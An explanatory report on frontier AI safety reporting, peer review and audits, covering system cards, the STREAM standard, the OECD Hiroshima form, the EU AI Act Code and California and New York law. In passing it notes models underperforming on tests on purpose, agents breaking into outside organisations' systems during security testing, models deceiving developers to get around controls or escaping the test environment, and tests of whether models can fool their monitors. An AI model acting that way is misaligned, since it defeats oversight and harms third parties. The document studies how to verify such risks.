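# Standard reporting and peer review in frontier AI development: what they can verify and what they cannot

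## What reporting, peer review and verification mean

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the category to general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so a model can drop out of it when its rivals improve. When a frontier developer releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, a document that gives test results, risks and safeguards. System cards are also called "model cards" or "model reports" (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, 2025). Many developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities they test for and what they will do when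 a model reaches them.

Outsiders rely on these documents because they have little else. They can question a released model and study its answers, but they cannot see the data and computing power that went into it, the versions the company kept for itself, the test logs, or the argument among staff about whether to release it. Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside testing as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. They expect non-public information to matter more over time. Some dangerous systems may run only inside the company that built them, a practice known as internal deployment. Developers also withhold details of safeguards and weapons-related tests that would help an attacker, and a more capable model may do badly in a test on purpose. Governments have the same problem. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible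 Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not cover foundation models, the general-purpose systems underneath today's chatbots.

Reporting on AI models is a recent practice. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that a trained model should come with a short "model card" describing its intended uses and its performance across different groups of people. Their examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. Reporting on risks such as weapons and sabotage came later. In July 2023 seven companies made commitments to the US government. Kolt and colleagues record that these included reporting their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses and letting third parties look for vulnerabilities. An executive order that October required some reporting to the government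 for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. Both sets of promises were voluntary, and neither named anyone to check that the companies kept them, though laws in California and the European Union now require some of this reporting.

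### Reports, reviews and audits

A self-report is information that a company or state supplies about itself and that nobody else has checked. Most of a typical system card is self-report. A standard report answers a fixed set of questions in a fixed form, so that readers can compare developers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a detailed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It lists 28 criteria in six categories, which developers can use as a checklist and readers can use to grade the report. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because existing reports often gave third parties too little information to judge whether a test was any good. A standard of this kind changes what the developer has to disclose, but the developer still supplies the facts, so even a complete report is a self-report until somebody else checks it.

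In peer review, others with comparable expertise examine a developer's evidence or models. They may be rival developers, independent researchers or another state's experts. This can go further than journal review, where the referee normally sees only the manuscript. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. Around the same time, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, working from the company's own risk assessment.

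An audit is an examination by an independent body against a stated standard, and it ends in a formal conclusion. Unlike a peer reviewer, who can just list criticisms, an auditor must commit to a finding that people who never saw the evidence will rely on. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state its level of assurance. The lowest level involves a few weeks' work on one system, and the highest involves continuous monitoring designed to catch deliberate deception. Either a review or an audit can be an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff.

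Verification, unlike the other terms, names a result. To verify a claim is to establish that it is true using evidence that does not depend on the word of whoever made it. The field uses the word more loosely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines it as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, and Brundage and colleagues apply it to any activity of confirming a specific claim. The strict sense is worth keeping because an audit can end without meeting it. At the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four audit levels, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. Verification can also happen without an audit, as when a researcher at a rival company reruns a published test and gets the same answer.

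### Correctness and completeness

A report is correct if every statement in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing it should contain. The distinction comes from nuclear safeguards. Inspectors check what a state has declared and also look for undeclared material, as the International Atomic Energy Agency explains in its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022).

A reviewer can check a report's correctness by testing the statements in it, and a well-chosen sample may be enough. Checking completeness requires a list from another source to compare with the report, because omitted items don't appear in the report itself. Suppose a developer ran fifteen tests and published twelve. A reviewer who repeats all twelve and gets the same results has shown that the report is correct, but knows nothing about the other three.

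Judging whether a report is complete also requires a rule about what belongs in it. If nobody asked the developer to list every test, the three missing tests may mislead readers without breaking any rule. A standard report helps because its questions define a full answer, but only for matters the drafters thought of.

Either property can fail through carelessness or by design. Kolt and colleagues treat inadvertent and deliberate misreporting as the same hazard for anyone who relies on the report, but deliberate misreporting is much harder for a checker to detect. Sampling catches careless work fairly well but does much worse against someone who knows where the sample will fall. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect their two lower levels of audit to find mistakes but mostly miss fraud.

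### Five kinds of claim

What a checker can establish depends on what the developer claimed. In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model and writes in the system card that it gives novices no meaningful help with a biological weapon. The developer bases this statement on a trial in which people with no training in biology attempted harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. The statement depends on five separate claims.

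| Kind of claim | What it amounts to | In the invented system card |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The test ran as described | Sixty novices took part, thirty with the model and thirty with only a search engine |
| Capability | The model can or cannot do something | Nobody in either group finished the tasks, so the model adds nothing that matters |
| Safeguard | The protections work | Filters on the released product block requests about dangerous pathogens |
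| Conduct | The company does what it says it does | The safety committee saw the results before release, as the company's framework requires |
| Completeness | Nothing relevant is missing | No other result points the other way (developers often leave this one unstated) |

The method claim is the easiest to confirm. The evidence is a protocol dated before the trial began, a record of which version of the model the participants used, their transcripts and the graders' score sheets. The developer holds nearly all of it, and any contractor that recruited the volunteers holds some. An outsider can compare these records with the published description or, better, repeat part of the work. Among other things, Brundage and colleagues ask that an audit at their second level reproduce a sample of the company's own tests.

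One novice who completes the tasks with the model's help, and could not have done so without it, is enough to show that the model can help, but no number of failures can prove that it cannot. If *p* is the true chance that a novice with the model succeeds, the chance that all thirty novices fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 9.5%. By the usual statistical convention, thirty failures are therefore compatible with a model that would enable nearly one novice in ten to complete the tasks. Somebody also has to decide how much improvement over a search engine counts as "meaningful".

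The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make through prompts, tools or extra training to bring out the most the model can do. This is a bigger concern than sample size. Testing a novice who has had an afternoon's practice is a weak test of what a patient novice might get from the model after months. Brundage and colleagues point out that testers need a version of the model without its safeguards to estimate an upper bound on the risk, and only the developer can provide that. Biosecurity specialists know which laboratory steps stop amateurs, but some of them work in government and are not free to talk. Nobody has the evidence for part of the claim. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for the people who built them.

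A safeguard claim matters when the capability claim fails. "Gives no help" can mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but refuses to share it. In the second case, the claim depends on the refusals and filters. Outsiders are better placed to check these, because skilled testers can attack the public product and report what gets through. A successful attack refutes the claim, but a failed one supports it only for the configuration tested and the effort the testers made. The company may later loosen a filter or give a particular customer a version with different guardrails, and only the company has the settings and monitoring records that would show this. Someone who steals a copy of the model can also run it without the filters, so part of the evidence for this claim concerns the company's computer security.

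The relevant evidence for the conduct claim is the committee's minutes, the release checklist and the dated sign-off, which the company holds. These documents can prove that a meeting took place, but only the people in the room can say whether the committee could have delayed the release. Brundage and colleagues therefore add staff interviews to the documents, and they concede that their lowest level of audit cannot detect a gap between paperwork and practice. Some conduct claims are promises, such as an undertaking to repeat the trial after every major update, and no evidence available on the day of publication can confirm that the company will keep them.

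To show that a report is complete, the developer would have to show that there was no second trial with a worse result, no stronger version of the model already in use inside the company, and no specialist who tested it and objected. A full log of experiments would help a lot, but the developer keeps the log, so outsiders would still have to trust the developer. Employees, contractors and the firms that rent out computing power have independent evidence. Brundage and colleagues put some hope in compute accounting, which means tracking the use of computing power closely enough to notice an undisclosed training run, but in January 2026 they judged that audits with that depth of access were at the very least very difficult. Even if compute accounting worked, it would be better at detecting a large secret training run, which uses an enormous amount of computing power, than an unwelcome result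 from a trial with sixty volunteers, which uses almost none. Outsiders would probably hear of such a result only from somebody who was there.

The five claims can come apart. An auditor might confirm the method and the conduct in full while the headline remains false, because the stand-in tasks were so hard that no amount of good advice would have got a beginner through them. Much of the disagreement about reporting and review is about which of these claims each mechanism can reach, and there are four main positions:

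- Standard reports do most of the work, because developers who must all answer the same questions in public can be compared, criticised and held to their answers.
- Peers must check the reports, because only people who run such tests themselves know where they go wrong.
- Only auditors with inside access can verify the claims that matter, because the decisive records are confidential and the company has a stake in how they read.
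- Rival states need evidence that does not come from the reporting party at all, such as measurements taken from the computing hardware, because neither side will accept the other's word or easily agree on an auditor.

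## What frontier developers must report, and to whom

No single authority receives reports from every frontier developer. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic answers a voluntary questionnaire from the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies). It files confidential documents with the European Commission, and it publishes and files documents under Californian law. From 1 January 2027 it will have to give New York State much the same documents as California. The four schemes cover similar subjects but give the recipient very different powers if it doubts a report.

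In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers report to it every quarter on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The proposal relied on the executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked before the Bureau had issued a final rule. Under both state laws, the state may let developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of its own, if one is introduced that is about as strict.

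### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, and in 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor which organisations were carrying them out. The OECD launched a reporting form in February 2025. The first version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven parts. They cover topics such as whether and how outside experts help to assess risks, and the protection of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. All 39 questions are about the organisation's practices, and none requires the result of a test on a named model. A developer could therefore complete the form truthfully without disclosing whether its newest system can help somebody build a weapon.

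According to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, the first 19 reports came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also from telecoms companies, small consultancies and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The total for 2025 reached 25. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which has separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI. It also covers AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. At the launch, OECD (2026) reported that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. By 30 November 2026 the OECD listed 35 reports for the year, including new ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Mistral AI, a French developer that had made the pledge, was not yet on the list. Meta and xAI are not listed for either year.

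The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analyses the answers from 20 organisations. Another OECD page gives the number as 25, probably because five of that year's reports arrived after the analysis came out. Larger developers tended to have more advanced methods for assessing risks to society as a whole, according to MLex's summary in *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and often passed information to clients through contracts. OECD (2025) also describes increasingly sophisticated testing, including developers attacking their own models and using AI tools to study how those models behave.

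These findings are self-reported, and some answers do little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. In the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early look at the first 19 reports, every participant claimed to manage risk in several layers. The answers are more useful where they differ. Companies that sell to consumers often published model cards, while those that sell to other businesses tended to inform their clients privately. Openness about training data also varied a great deal.

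OECD staff confirm only that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Each organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD may ask for supporting material that is not public, and it may remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or for acting against its own submission. Removal is the only penalty, and because the OECD doesn't examine the answers, someone else would have to supply the evidence for it. The form mostly asks for conduct claims, with some about safeguards. The OECD cannot compel evidence for any of the five kinds of claim.

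### The EU's Code of Practice and the powers behind it

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American schemes. Providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

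The Act states the duties in general terms, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider may show that it complies with the Act in another way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Most of the relevant providers have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

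A signatory sends three kinds of document to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. These include its safety framework and a Model Report for each model, normally due by the time the model goes on the EU market. The Model Report describes the model, how the developer assessed its risks and what it did about them. It must also cover the model's use inside the company, for example in developing other models. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

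The third document is the serious-incident report. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Code also sets deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, or may have been, so a company that monitors its models poorly will report late. A first report can be incomplete, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* advises providers to record what they don't yet know and to add any safeguard failures and any pattern of near misses later.

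For the first year the AI Office had no power to enforce these duties and relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, require access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still describes dialogue as the first choice and the new powers as a fallback.

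As written, the European Commission's right of access is broader than the access outside evaluators have usually obtained by asking. Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can require access to model weights, source code and the computers that host the model. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own staff have, and more if it needs it. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the tests and prepare for them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

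Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model only if the documents it has obtained are insufficient to judge compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risk across the EU. Staffing also limits this power. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that about 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety shortly before the powers took effect.

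#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

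It is less clear how far companies were obliged to answer the requests. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the AI Office headed them "Simple request for information". Under the related rules for AI systems (products built on a model), a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if its reply is incorrect or misleading. For models, Mondaq describes a power to require documents, backed by fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

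The requests came after OpenAI acknowledged in July that its models had broken into a platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The platform was Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports but said that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies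 themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

Her account shows how hard it is to get a complete record of incidents, even for a regulator that can impose fines. The AI Office was relying partly on newspapers to find out about incidents, and a company with a duty to report cannot report what it failed to notice.

Some lawyers also argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it applies only to models already on the market and these models were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* relays a Commission official's answer that the rules don't apply during testing but begin to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. If that reading holds, the Commission may have no authority over an unreleased model until it has escaped. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI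 και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Of the four recipients, only the AI Office has legal power to test a model itself. It can therefore check claims about methods by rerunning a developer's tests, and examine claims about capabilities and safeguards with its own tests, which have the same limits as any others. It can demand the documents behind claims about conduct. It can also punish an incomplete answer once it knows that something is missing.

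### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (California State Legislature, 2025) was signed by Governor Newsom in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, defined as those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

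The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

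A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, its security and the risks of internal use. It must also comply with the framework, which turns a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. But the developer still writes the framework and chooses its own thresholds, and it may change them as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days.

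When a frontier developer releases a new model or a substantially modified one, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller companies must report little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information meets the requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

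Two further kinds of report go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and stay confidential. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal deployment a developer must disclose. They suggest that developers report, among other items, how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Without such a list, two companies could send the Office summaries that it cannot compare.

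The other confidential document is the incident report, due within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of "critical safety incident" is narrow. It includes theft of model weights or loss of control that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The only kind of incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, a developer whose agents broke into another company's servers would not have to report the break-in unless it involved such deception, an injury, or damage on a catastrophic scale. According to a California State Legislature analysis, late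 amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

The same amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum is always at least €15 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, breaches of the company's own framework, and materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, so a developer that sincerely overestimates its safeguards after competent testing is unlikely to be penalized.

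SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand test logs, question staff or examine a model, so the Office cannot check any of the five kinds of claim by itself. It reads the incident reports and, from January 2027, must produce a yearly summary without company names. The Attorney General can challenge false statements and broken promises in court, where a company may have to produce its records, but first needs a reason to suspect the company.

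Employees are the most likely source of that suspicion. The law forbids a developer to retaliate against staff who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. These whistleblower provisions are the only part of SB 53 that could bring an omitted result to the state's attention without the company's cooperation. The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who hears about a suppressed test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

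### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law is nearly the same as California's. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It covers models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. The wording differs slightly, since New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

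A bigger difference is that reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. It must file internal-use summaries quarterly unless the office agrees to a different schedule. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement every two years naming its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, plus $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement.

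The office may also make rules, including new reporting requirements. It could specify what an internal-use summary must contain, or ask for more information after an incident. But the act does not give it access to models and, unlike California's law, has no whistleblower provision. The New York office will therefore be able to request better information than its Californian counterpart, but will have no stronger means of checking it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an outside audit. Separate measures in Illinois and California address outside audits, as does the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026.

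| | Hiroshima framework | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | Voluntary | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| **Who reports** | Any organisation in an eligible country | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds as California |
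| **What** | Answers about the organisation's practices | Framework, Model Reports, serious incidents | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, critical safety incidents | As in California, plus a disclosure statement |
| **When** | Yearly | Model Report normally by market release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Transparency report by release; internal-use summaries quarterly; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
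| **To whom** | OECD | AI Office | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Published?** | In full | Summaries only, where needed | Frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions | As in California, plus a list of companies that have filed disclosure statements |
| **Does anyone check?** | Only that the form is complete and the organisation eligible | The Commission may demand documents and test models | The Office reviews incident reports but cannot test models | As in California, though the office may add reporting rules |
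| **Penalty for a false or missing report** | Removal from the list | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for disclosure statements |
| **Claims the recipient can check** | None | Method, capability and safeguard by testing; conduct through documents; completeness in part | None itself; the Attorney General can contest false statements and broken promises in court | As in California |

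## The case for standard reporting

Supporters of standard reports argue that a developer's account of its own tests is much easier to judge beside a rival's. In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published results from versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled margins of error but no scores for human experts. The reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the experts' scores but no labelled margins of error. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al.) compares the reports side by side, which makes these gaps obvious. None of the three companies could easily argue that its missing figure was impossible to publish, because a competitor had published it.

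The same comparison shows that each company could have improved its report a good deal by copying the other two. Reed and his co-authors checked the three reports against 23 reporting criteria, and 16 of these were met, in full or in part, by at least one report. Yet the best-documented test in the Claude Opus 4 report met only 11 of the 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of the 19 that applied to it.

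Governments need reports in the same form to tell whether a dangerous ability has appeared in one model or is spreading across the industry. In some areas nobody can yet track industry-wide trends. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that standardised data on progress in fairness, privacy and explainability does not exist. Kolt and colleagues also expect scrutiny to push less careful developers to invest more in safety. Finally, Charnock and colleagues describe disclosures as a record that outsiders can use to assess a company's later claims and practices.

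### Who should see what

Supporters think some information should stay unpublished. Under the scheme Kolt and colleagues propose, developers would tell only governments how they train their current and planned models, including the architecture, data and computing power. Governments, other developers and independent specialists would receive risk assessments, evidence of dangerous capabilities, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses. In biosecurity, for example, only governments would receive a list of the biology papers and datasets used in training, while all three groups would see the results of tests of whether the model can explain how to make a controlled pathogen.

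A developer would receive its rivals' safety information only if it contributed its own. Kolt and colleagues hope that this rule would encourage companies to take part and stop others from benefiting without contributing. Some reports could go to rivals and specialists without the company's name, to protect its reputation, although the recipients might still identify it from the tests described. Safety information is also hard to separate from commercially sensitive information. A new method for making a model behave as intended is both a safeguard that rivals should hear about and a technical advance that its developer may want to keep secret. The scheme also works only if the government can keep the material secure, understand it and act on it, which Kolt and colleagues say will take time and skilled people.

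Models that a company uses only in-house are harder to assess because outsiders can't try them. Charnock and colleagues list questions for developers under four headings: capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. A developer would say how its internal models relate to the ones it sells, which uses it prohibits, who has access, and whether testers have tried to make a model fool the systems that monitor it. It would also report what share of its inference (the computing used to run models rather than train them) goes to internal models. If that share rises sharply, an outsider can infer that the company is automating more of its own research.

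The public would get summaries, and regulators or trusted third parties would get the details. Charnock and colleagues would keep some figures private because news of a big shift towards internal use might lead competitors to speed up their own automation. They accept that confidentiality cannot protect a company from a regulator that finds the details alarming, but that is an advantage for anyone who wants oversight.

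### Reporting a dangerous-capability test properly

The STREAM standard applies the argument to one narrow kind of evidence, sets of questions or tasks that measure a model's chemical and biological abilities. Its first version doesn't cover trials with human volunteers. For most of its 28 criteria, *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives half a point for meeting a defined minimum and a full point for a fuller answer. All the information must be in the model report itself, so that readers don't have to search other papers for it.

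The developer first explains what the test measures. It describes the kind of attacker it is worried about, the attacker's goal, and which of the model's abilities would help. It states what score would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether it chose that score before running the test. It then gives a sample question with dangerous details blacked out, the number of questions, the form of the answers, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If another AI model did the grading, the developer names it and says whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts. This matters because some AI graders recognise and favour answers from their own model family.

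Three criteria cover elicitation. The developer reports the exact version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, and the prompts, tools and time the model had. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. The developer also reports the average score, and often the best one, since a single dangerous answer may matter more than a mediocre average. It adds a margin of error, the number of runs, and the results of any important variations, such as a run with fewer safeguards.

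A score of 60% means little by itself, so the standard calls for a comparison with people, preferably experts. The developer reports how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how much time they had and what they could look up. Their motivation also matters, because experts who don't try hard will make the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. For instance, a smaller company might show that its model scores below a more capable one already on the market.

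The last criteria connect the result to the decision. The developer states its conclusion about the risk, which evidence counted most, and what result would have changed its mind. It also forecasts how the model's performance might improve over the next few months, says how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and describes any notable disagreement among them.

#### An invented example

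A developer's system card might contain only this: "The model scored 41% on a test of virology troubleshooting, compared with 38% for its predecessor. We conclude that it would not meaningfully help anyone to build a biological weapon." A report that met the standard might describe the same test like this.

| Item | What the fuller report adds |
|---|---|
| What the test measures | Whether the model can rescue a novice whose laboratory work has gone wrong. Before testing, the company told a government institute that a score below the expert average would be strong evidence that it cannot, and that a higher score would call for more tests |
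| Questions and grading | 100 questions. The model must select every correct option and no wrong ones. Two outside virologists checked the answers |
| Elicitation | The 41% is for the release version, which refused to answer 22 questions. A version without refusal training scored 53%. Neither could search the web |
| Human baseline | 20 paid virologists with doctorates, who could search the web but not use AI, averaged 36% |
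| Uncertainty | One run per version. 95% confidence intervals: 31–51% for the release version, 43–63% for the version without refusals, 30–42% for the experts |
| Bearing on the decision | The company cannot rule out the dangerous ability. It is releasing the model because it believes its filters will block such requests, and would have delayed if outside testers had got past them |

The fuller version contradicts one conclusion that readers would probably draw from the short version, that the model knows little virology, and undermines another, that it has barely improved. The model got 41 of the 78 questions it answered right, or about 53%, so refusals lowered its overall score. On the questions it answered, it did better than the experts, even though they could search the web and it could not. A user who gave it web access might get even better answers. The three-point gain over the previous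 model is weak evidence of how much the model has improved, because it is well inside a margin of error of about ten points either way and a change in how often the model refuses could also have caused it.

More importantly, the reader learns that the company's conclusion depends on its filters. The short version reads as a claim that the model lacks the ability, but the company's position is that the model has or may have it and that the safeguards will hold. A sceptical reader now knows to ask how hard the testers tried to get past the filters and how well the company guards the model against theft. The reader must still take the company's word that the 20 virologists existed.

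Real reports have had similar problems. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. It had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format, where they must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio recommends the harder format, but it published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and his co-authors added expert scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Anthropic reported results from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without printing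 a sample, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or just recall. None of the three companies stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

### What the graders find

Some assessments also apply a fixed set of questions to whole companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores companies' written commitments. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades safety practices more broadly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much companies disclose about their main models, from training data to effects on users.

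| | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | 12 safety frameworks | 9 companies | 13 companies |
| **Method** | 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power | Seven experts grade six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026 | 100 indicators, scored from reports by seven companies and the researchers' own searches on the other six |
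| **Top** | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ | IBM, 95 out of 100 |
| **Middle** | Median 18% | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, C; Meta, D+; Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, D− | Average 41 |
| **Bottom** | Cohere, 8% | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

The framework study supports the claim that companies could learn from each other. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The largest gap is in governance, where it would score 75% against a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often promise to act "as appropriate" or say they "may consider" a pause, which makes it hard to show that a company broke a commitment.

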